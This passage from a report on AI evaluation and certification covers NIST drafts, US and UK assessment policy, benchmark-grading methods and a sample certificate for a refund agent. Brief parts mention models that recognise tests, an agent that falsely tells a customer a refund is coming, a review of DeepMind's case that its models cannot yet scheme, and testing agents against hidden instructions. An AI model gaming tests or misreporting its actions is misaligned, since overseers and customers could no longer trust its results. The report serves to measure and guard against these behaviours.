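The management certificate still has some value to a product certifier because a test covers only the version tested. Good management makes it more likely that the shop will keep the logs, notice when its supplier changes the model, and test again. A buyer who expects frequent updates has reason to want both the certificate and the test.

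### American drafts and the network's guidance

In the United States, NIST has written in much more detail about how to test, but its guidance is voluntary and much of it is in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. Comments closed in March, and the international network was still citing the draft in July. CAISI's statistical report, AI 800-3, is a separate document.

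In August, NIST released a draft of AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which has a broader method. The framework describes four stages for building a custom assessment (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation chooses "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to whatever it wants to measure. For example, the refund shop might want to measure compliance with its policy. One block could be confirmation before payment, the event could be a set of simulated conversations, and the tool could be a program that compares the time of each payment with the time of the customer's "yes".

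ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests. A test that fits the shop's own work should be more valid for that shop. But if another shop builds a different test, nobody can compare the two agents' scores, and a certifier can't apply the same pass mark to both.

NIST has two further projects in progress. It opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February. Uplift is how much a system improves people's ability to do a task. In 2025, NIST also published an outline for a general standard on AI testing, which it intended to fit with the ISO/IEC standards on the same subject.

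The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is narrower and more practical. One of its main warnings is against adjusting prompts and settings on the same items used for the final score, because the adjustments then suit those particular items and the score comes out too high. As a starting point, the network suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70% to 80% of the items and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score.

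In a certification test, this split would leave only 23 to 35 of τ-bench's 115 retail items for the final run. If an agent passed each of those items once, the tester could put an upper limit of about 8% to 12% on its failure rate, compared with 2.6% if it passed the full set. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that a large set needs a smaller share for tuning. A certifier could also have the developer tune the agent on the developer's own items and save the whole official set for the final run.

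The network wants testers to keep complete logs of the model and the grader, including the model version, the settings and the exact version of the test code. They should also record which company hosted the model, because hosts sometimes run a compressed or misconfigured copy, so the same model can do worse on one service than on another.

Besides agents and the interpretation of results, the guidance leaves out building new tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, assessment by subject experts, uplift studies, and the emerging field of open-world evaluations. It also leaves out propensity, or how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The guidance therefore doesn't cover a claim that the refund agent asks before paying, both because the claim is about an agent and because it is about a propensity.

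### What a complete report can hide

Canada's AI safety institute, in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks testers to report enough information for readers to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. According to the AI Security Institute, the Canadian post favours as much openness as possible but accepts that testers should withhold some details, such as questions about chemical weapons or successful methods of defeating safeguards.

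*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of advice into a form with 27 questions, some of them mandatory. The questions cover who made the evaluation, its purpose, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works, and what evidence there is for its reliability and validity. Bordes and colleagues point out that a test for developers needs to be fast and help find faults, while a test for deployment has to account for rare but serious errors. A certifier could use the stated purpose to reject a test that wasn't designed for certification.

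But a complete form does not show that a test is good. A factsheet for τ-bench could accurately state that the grader compares the final database with the correct one. The reader would still have to work out that an agent can pass 38% of the airline tasks by doing nothing.

### Who may evaluate in the United States

American lawmakers disagree about both what the tests should show and who should run them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes several competing proposals. Some would require independent audits of certain uses. Others would create a market of private "independent verification organizations" that certify models against specific requirements. Still others would give the work to a single independent body, to a government agency that approves systems before release, or to outsiders stationed inside AI companies.

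California has gone furthest with disclosure. Its 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to state how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to use any. In October 2026, News From The States reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, though lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

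In its original 2025 form, the Californian bill SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Under such a law, a test that was too lenient would mislead buyers and also make it harder for victims to get compensation.

At the federal level, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing advanced models and ban the release of models that skip the programme. Anthropic circulated a lighter bill in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called Anthropic's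 bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

Licensing evaluators matters because a developer that can hire anyone can look for a lenient one. But a licensing authority needs a way to tell which evaluators are competent, and the agreed methods it would test them on are mostly still drafts, as described above.

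The White House has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, which it said it had finalised on 3 August 2026. It released neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), so outsiders can't judge what a good result would prove.

### Britain starts with the assessors

The previous British government's 2025 AI assurance roadmap works towards certifying the individual professionals who test AI systems. Its first steps were a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology valued the country's AI assurance industry at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if obstacles to adopting AI disappeared.

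This order makes sense while methods are changing, because a professional can learn a new method faster than a standards body can approve one. In the meantime, though, a certified assessor who runs a benchmark with a faulty answer key will get the same wrong result as anyone else, and the qualification may make buyers less likely to question it.

### Approving the simulator before its results

Vehicle and medical-device regulators have dealt with a similar problem for longer, because manufacturers want to replace some physical tests with computer simulations. These regulators assess whether the simulation is credible separately from how well the product performs in it.

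Under the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, a manufacturer can use simulation as part of its evidence for type approval, the official permission to sell a type of vehicle. The manufacturer must first show that the simulation is credible. United Nations guidelines on testing automated vehicles take the same approach and list five properties to assess: what the simulation can represent, how closely it matches real data, whether its code and data are sound, whether the people using it have the right training and procedures, and whether it suits the driving conditions in question.

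The manufacturer checks the software for coding and numerical errors, then varies inputs such as tyre grip to find out which ones affect the results most. It also runs the same manoeuvres in the simulation and on a test track. If, for example, the real car stops in 38 metres on a wet road and the simulated one in 35, the simulation makes the car look safer than it is, so the manufacturer has to correct it or use it only for dry roads. The approval authority can audit all this work and ask for physical tests of its own.

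The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance in 2023 on computer models used in applications to sell medical devices. It draws on a 2018 engineering standard, ASME V&V 40. The manufacturer first states the question the model will help answer and exactly how it will use the model. It then rates the risk of relying on the model, based on how much the model influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The higher the risk, the more closely the model has to agree with experiments.

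Suppose a company makes a heart stent in 12 sizes and simulates the stress on each. If it uses the simulation only to find the size most likely to crack, and then tests that size in a laboratory, an inaccurate model can do limited damage. If the simulation replaces the laboratory test, the company needs much better evidence that the same software is accurate.

The refund shop could apply this approach to its simulated customers. If it uses them to choose between two agents before a small pilot, they need only be roughly realistic. If they provide the main evidence for a certificate, the shop should set a tolerance in advance, perhaps that the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers differ by no more than three percentage points. With success rates near 70%, showing this at 95% confidence would take about 1,800 simulated and 1,800 real conversations, even if the two rates were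 identical. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the difference was as large as 14 points.

Simulated customers are harder to validate than simulated cars. Engineers know the equations for braking and metal fatigue, so a model that agrees with a dozen physical tests is probably also right for conditions in between. Customers have no such equations, so a simulator could reproduce the average success rate and still never produce the one request in a thousand that makes the agent pay without asking. To check for that directly, the shop would need about as many real conversations as the simulator was supposed to replace.

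The FDA limited its 2023 guidance to models based on physics or other known mechanisms, which excludes machine learning. But in January 2025 it proposed a similar seven-step method for AI models that support decisions about drugs, so it evidently expects the approach to work for some AI. The AI Act has nothing comparable for most high-risk uses. A supplier of hiring software, for example, must show that the software is accurate, but nobody has to approve the test used to show this.

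### Should outside assessment be compulsory?

The first argument for compulsory assessment is that a company assessing itself chooses the test items and the pass threshold, and loses sales if its product fails. Outside assessors who depend on the company's permission, as METR and Britain's institute do, can lose access at any time. Better access can change their views, as it did when METR's reviewers saw the examples missing from Anthropic's public report. A rule that applied to everyone would also stop careful developers from falling months behind careless ones.

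Some opponents, such as Raposo, think the existing duties are too heavy. Others support outside assessment but doubt that requiring it by law would produce useful assessments. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks or protect companies more than the public. Among other examples, it cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

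The New York audit rests on a simple ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the software selects 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.80. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to report uncertainty. With so few applicants, the 95% interval runs from about 0.59 to 1.09, so the software might be putting women at a serious disadvantage or slightly favouring them. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software picks people who can do the job. Employers have a lot of freedom to decide that the law doesn't cover their software, and *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked.

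If developers choose and pay their assessors, an assessor who fails too many products will lose business. A regulator could remove the incentive to pass products by assigning assessors and collecting the fees, but it would need enough expertise to do this well. There may also be too few qualified assessors, since the European code makes an exception for developers who can't find one.

The other main objection is that the science isn't ready, which was the UK institute's position in 2024. This is truer for some claims than for others. A compulsory test of whether the refund agent asks before it pays would be feasible now, but no current test can establish that an advanced model would never evade human control. A law that required a pass or fail on that question would make assessors guess.

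A legislature could still make assessment compulsory in such cases without requiring assessors to reach a verdict. It could require developers to give assessors the model, its written reasoning, the logs and enough computing power, and allow the assessors to report that the evidence is inconclusive. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report was a voluntary arrangement much like this.

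## Tiers of trust, and the evidence a certificate needs

An assessor who is free to report that evidence is inconclusive needs a way to decide when the evidence is good enough. Several groups have published methods for grading evaluations, but the methods measure different things, so an evaluation can do well on one and still be no use to a certifier.

### Grading a benchmark's precautions

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a method for scoring how well a benchmark's developers have guarded against known problems. To build it, the team read the public documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it, called failure modes, and 196 precautions, called mitigations. Each benchmark gets a score from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: correctness, consistency, comprehensiveness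 (how much of the intended use it covers), intelligibility (whether users can understand the results) and longevity (how long it stays useful).

The calculation starts from

risk = severity × likelihood

Both numbers run from 0 to 1, and the likelihood is 1 until the benchmark's developers take a precaution. For example, failure mode 46 is that AI developers can run the benchmark as often as they like, which lets them tune their models to it. Its severity is 0.8, so the risk starts at 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts on-demand testing, and McGregor and colleagues estimate that this lowers the likelihood by 70%. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24, and AILuminate receives the difference, 0.56 points. A further precaution that halved the likelihood would reduce the risk to 0.12.

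AILuminate had the highest average over the five dimensions, at 74. MMLU scored 40 and GSM8K 31. Most benchmarks scored very low on longevity (GPQA scored 5), largely because academic researchers publish their questions so that others can repeat the work.

BenchRisk's severities and likelihoods are expert judgements. When five reviewers scored BBQ separately, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.53. At least one of BenchRisk's developers also worked on AILuminate. In future versions, benchmark developers will state which precautions they have taken without having to provide evidence. The score measures precautions rather than errors, so somebody still has to audit the answer key.

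### Grading the grader

Caban proposes a minimum agreement between graders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, that rises with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 when the score decides whether a company can release or certify a product. The 0.67 and 0.80 thresholds match Krippendorff's own guidance for tentative and reliable conclusions, while 0.70 is Caban's proposal. Caban also wants agreement of at least 0.70 between results with simulated and real users, and calls that figure a round-number convention.

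These thresholds don't apply to fixed rules. For other graders, alpha depends heavily on which sessions the tester chooses. The judge from the earlier example catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If half the sessions in the sample are harmful, its alpha against a perfect human grader is 0.88, which is above the strictest threshold. In the shop's real traffic, where one session in a thousand is harmful, its alpha is 0.07. A certifier should therefore ask for the judge's rates of misses and false alarms, which don't depend on how common harmful sessions are.

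### Grading the source of the evidence

Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStripes*, place one released version of an agent on a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes". They rate 40 capabilities from 0 to 3, such as whether actions with real-world effects wait for a person's approval. They record separately how they know, and give more credit for stronger evidence:

| Source of the evidence | Credit |
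|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| The developer's own runs | 0.85 |
| A published suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| Tests by the assessor or an independent party | 1.00 |

A capability's score is its rating divided by 3, multiplied by the credit for the evidence behind it. A strong safeguard that appears only in the manual scores 1 × 0.50 = 0.50, slightly more than an adequate safeguard in the code, which scores 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. Naik and colleagues limit this problem with minimum requirements. An agent can't get more than two stripes until actual runs demonstrate its main safety behaviours, and it can't get all seven without testing by a party independent of both the developer and the assessor.

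Naik and colleagues set the credits by their own judgement and have not calibrated them. They tried the method on 30 public agents, with language models judging only the agents' code and documentation. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the models saw a different selection of evidence. These results support Naik and colleagues' statement that a level is not a certification.

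Independent testing can also be too brief to prove much. To show that an agent resists instructions hidden in the material it reads, AgentStripes requires at least 20 attacks, each run five times, with no successes. If each attack either always works or never does, a clean result means that up to about 14% of such attacks could still succeed. Even if all 100 runs were independent, up to 3% could.

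### Grading the assessor's access

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). That month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that develop the most capable models.

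At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing one system through its ordinary programming interface, and take most of the company's statements on trust. They can find glaring problems but not deliberate concealment. METR's ten-day assessment of Mythos 5.1 was probably close to this level. At level 2, auditors spend months reading internal documents, interviewing staff, repeating a sample of the company's own tests, and checking that the model they tested is the one customers use.

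Level 3 would give auditors access to everything for several years, and level 4 would let them detect active deception well enough to verify an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues don't consider either feasible yet. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and level 2 would cost $1 million or more, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

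Good access makes it easier to spot a bad test but doesn't improve it. Suppose the water-bottle test had a high BenchRisk score, and an independent laboratory ran it with full access to the shop's systems. The grader is a fixed rule, so Caban's thresholds would not apply. An agent that never asks for confirmation would still pass unless someone compared the grader's rule with the claim on the certificate.

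### Four tiers

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a general rule that an organisation should act on a decision only if confidence in the evidence for it exceeds a threshold, which the organisation sets in advance according to the stakes. In their example, two hospitals use the same diagnostic model and both measure 94% accuracy. One introduced the model through a randomised rollout and records every case in which a doctor overrules it, while the other has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend its decision to use the model.

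Srivastava and Sah do not specify how to calculate the confidence. The scheme below uses a list of requirements instead. It combines the methods above with the evidence in earlier sections, and no standards body has adopted it.

| | Exploration | Comparison | Deployment decision | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What should we look into? | Which system is better? | Should we use this system here? | Can other people rely on it? |
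| Tasks | Any that might reveal a problem | Sound tasks, the same for every system | A fair sample of the job | A fair sample that the developer has not seen |
| Amount of testing | A few runs | Enough to detect a gap that matters | Enough to clear the pass mark despite chance | The same, with a pass rule fixed in advance |
| Grader | A person reads some runs | No favouritism towards any system | Known rates of misses and false alarms | The same, confirmed by the assessor |
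| Cheating and recognised tests | Noted when found | Transcript checks for every system | An estimate of the effect on the score | The same, or testing during ordinary work |
| Evidence from real use | None | Some sign that rankings carry over | A supervised pilot | A pilot, then continuous monitoring |
| Assessor | Anyone | Anyone who discloses the setup | The organisation that will use the system | A body independent of developer and user |
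| Lifetime | Not applicable | Until a model or the setup changes | Until the system or its use changes | A fixed expiry date and a list of retest triggers |

An evaluation belongs in a tier only if it meets every requirement in the column. Averaging the requirements would be a mistake, because another 10,000 runs can't make up for a grader that doesn't account for confirmation.

A test that is too easy to rank good agents may still suit a certifier, so a test doesn't have to be able to compare agents before it can be used to certify them.

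The evidence also doesn't have to come only from tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists seven categories, including tests, expert judgement, formal methods and records from operation. For example, the shop could submit an engineer's inspection of the payment block described earlier.

### Where six capabilities stand

The next table gives the highest tier that typical tests of each capability can support now. These placements are judgements, and a particular test may belong in a higher or lower tier.

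| Capability | Highest tier | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Comparison, for gaps of more than a few points | Broken tasks, and patches that pass tests but that maintainers reject |
| Mathematics | Comparison, or deployment if a program checks every answer in use | Little evidence that scores carry over to users' own problems |
| Factual knowledge | Comparison | People get much worse results with a model than its exam scores suggest |
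| Tool-using agents | Comparison under one setup, or certification for a narrow job | Flawed graders, unrealistic customers and differences in setup |
| Dangerous capabilities | Deployment if the test finds the ability, exploration if it doesn't | A clean result is weak evidence that the ability is absent |
| Honesty | Exploration | No good record of honesty in use, and models that recognise tests |

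A company can get more useful evidence from coding tests by building its own from recent issues in its projects and having its maintainers review a sample of the agent's patches. The results can support a decision to use the agent on those projects, but they would be little evidence of how well it works on anyone else's code.

Mathematics is unusual because users can often check the answer instead of trusting the system. When a model writes a proof in a formal language, a proof-checking program verifies each step, so the number of earlier failed attempts hardly matters. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem the user wanted to solve.

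Tool-using agents have the widest range because the term covers everything from open-ended web research to a single refund procedure. A narrow job has a limited set of requests, a record of what the agent did, and real customers to test it with. These advantages come from the job, so a general benchmark score for the same agent lacks them.

With dangerous capabilities, the tier depends on the result. If a model writes a working attack on a real system and can do so again, its developer has good reason to hold it back or add safeguards. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much weaker for harmful answers. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model gives such answers at a rate p or at half that rate. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

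[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 prompts, the size of one well-known safety benchmark, the odds fall by a factor of almost 14 if p is 1%, by only 23% if p is 0.1%, and by less than 3% if p is 0.01%. Kaur audited eight suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Testing by skilled attackers can be far more informative than running a long list of prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time, so one failed attempt divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the team were equally likely to succeed against both, its failure would not be evidence either way. Testers rarely know either percentage, so the benefit is hard to claim in practice.

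Tests of more complex behaviour have a similar limit. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not yet scheme, meaning secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Part of the argument relied on tests of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. The reviewers thought these tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that current models did not reliably show the particular behaviours in the suite.

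Honesty as a general trait is in the lowest tier, but some narrow forms of it are easy to test. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that tells a customer their refund is on its way after the refund request has timed out. A program can compare the agent's statement with the payment record, so the shop could test this kind of honesty as strictly as it tests confirmation, without deciding whether the agent is honest in general.

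### A certificate for the refund agent

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends that each use have its own profile. The profile sets the limits of the task, the thresholds, the required tests, the monitoring, and the conditions for suspension or renewal. Applied to the refund agent, with invented numbers, the certificate might read:

- Scope: version 4.2 of the agent, with its named model, instructions and tools, for ordinary returns of up to $100 in English-language chat at this shop. It excludes gift returns.
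- Requirements: the agent pays without the customer's confirmation in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and completes at least 85% of the returns that the policy allows.
- Pass rule: at most two unconfirmed refunds in 6,630 conversations, and at least 525 completions in a random sample of 600 allowed returns.
- Expiry: twelve months after issue.
- Retest triggers: a new model, changed instructions or tools, a new returns policy, a higher payment limit, or a new language or market.
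- Suspension: more than 50 unconfirmed refunds in a month.

The error allowance is based on the cost of a mistake. If the shop has 50,000 of these conversations a month, one unconfirmed refund in 1,000 means 50 a month, or at most $5,000. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) puts financial account management in its "high" risk tier, where failures are significant but recoverable. A $100 refund is at the mild end of that tier. The same allowance would be far too high for an agent that moves people's savings.

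The certificate requires the agent to complete returns because an agent that does nothing never makes an unconfirmed refund. An agent with a true completion rate of 85% would have just under a 5% chance of completing 525 or more of the 600.

If two failures are allowed, an agent that makes one unconfirmed refund in 10,000 conversations has a 97% chance of meeting this part of the pass rule, compared with 74% under the clean-record rule. An agent that fails at half the permitted rate still has only a 36% chance, so the shop should not apply with an agent that barely meets the permitted rate.

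The grader is a program that looks for the customer's agreement before each payment, and staff read every case it flags. Before the test, the certifier tries the program on 59 conversations with known violations, and it must catch them all. A program that misses more than 5% of violations has less than a 5% chance of catching all 59. If the program misses 5% or fewer, an agent at the limit produces at least 0.95 detectable violations per 1,000 conversations, and has at most a 5% chance of showing two or fewer in 6,630 conversations. Either way, an agent that breaks the limit has at most a 5% chance of getting the certificate. The test would need 6,294 conversations with a perfect grader, so allowing for missed violations makes it only about 5% longer. This calculation assumes that the 59 known violations resemble the ones this agent would make.

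The 6,630 conversations come from a supervised pilot with real customers, in which staff check every payment before releasing it. At 500 conversations a day, the pilot takes about two weeks. The agent can't have memorised these requests, and it has little chance of recognising a test because the conversations are ordinary work. But two weeks in spring include few gift returns, so the certificate doesn't cover gift returns until the shop has tested them.

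A pilot with ordinary customers also can't show how the agent handles people trying to trick it. The certifier should test that separately and report how many attacks were tried and how many succeeded.

After certification, the program keeps checking every conversation and staff keep reading what it flags. An agent exactly at the limit would cause more than 50 violations in about half of all months, so the shop needs an agent that stays somewhat below the limit to avoid suspension. The program may also develop blind spots as customers change how they write. Staff could read a random 300 unflagged conversations each month, but even if they found no violations, the program could still be missing violations in up to about 1% of conversations, which is ten times the allowance. The check would therefore reveal only a large blind spot.

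### Objections to certification

Any published threshold gives companies a target, and many will do no more than meet it. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which favours certification, describes how a regulatory minimum can become the most that firms do when they gain nothing by exceeding it. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise.

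The worry is justified when a company can meet a threshold without improving its product, for example by choosing a convenient sample for its alpha. It is much weaker for the refund certificate, since an agent can hardly pass a test of 6,630 real conversations without asking before it pays. The certifier can also print the measured limit alongside the pass, which gives the shop a reason to do better than the minimum. An agent with no violations in the pilot would have earned a limit of about one in 2,100.

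Papakonstantinou and colleagues suggest rewarding better systems with higher grades, as the LEED scheme does for green buildings. LEED gives partial credit in several areas, so a building can earn a certificate without being perfect in any of them. Partial credit works for granting benefits, such as better access to a service, but it would be a poor way to certify safety, because excellent documentation could offset unconfirmed refunds.

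Cost is a harder problem. A $300,000 audit is a small expense for a leading AI company but may be unaffordable for a new one. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that companies already produce much of the necessary evidence, such as test results and incident records, so certifiers mainly have to standardise and check it. That is plausible for large developers, but a small one may never have labelled a conversation.

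Small firms would be at a disadvantage even if certification were free, because they have fewer customers to test with. A shop with 20 return conversations a day would need 11 months to collect 6,630, and the certificate lasts only 12 months. It could make a weaker claim, of one unconfirmed refund in 100, which takes about 660 conversations, or a month. The agent's supplier could also pool results from many similar shops, leaving each shop to check its own policy and tools. The payment block may be the best choice for a small shop, since its cost doesn't depend on the number of customers.

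The last objection is that certification takes time. The delay does little harm in the case of the refund agent. The shop can keep using the certified version while the new one goes through its pilot, unless the supplier withdraws the old model. The shop can also use an uncertified agent at its own risk if it has enough evidence for a deployment decision.

That freedom could disappear if buyers began to insist on certificates. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing how companies protect customer data, which became effectively compulsory once large customers demanded it. They think AI certification could spread the same way, without new laws. A shortage of assessors could then keep good products off the market, so buyers should be willing to accept pilot results in the meantime.

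Delay matters most for the most capable models, for which nobody yet knows how to certify that a dangerous ability is absent. Their developers must restrict access, add safeguards or release on incomplete evidence. Issuing a certificate sooner would make the release look better supported than it is, because it would add no evidence.
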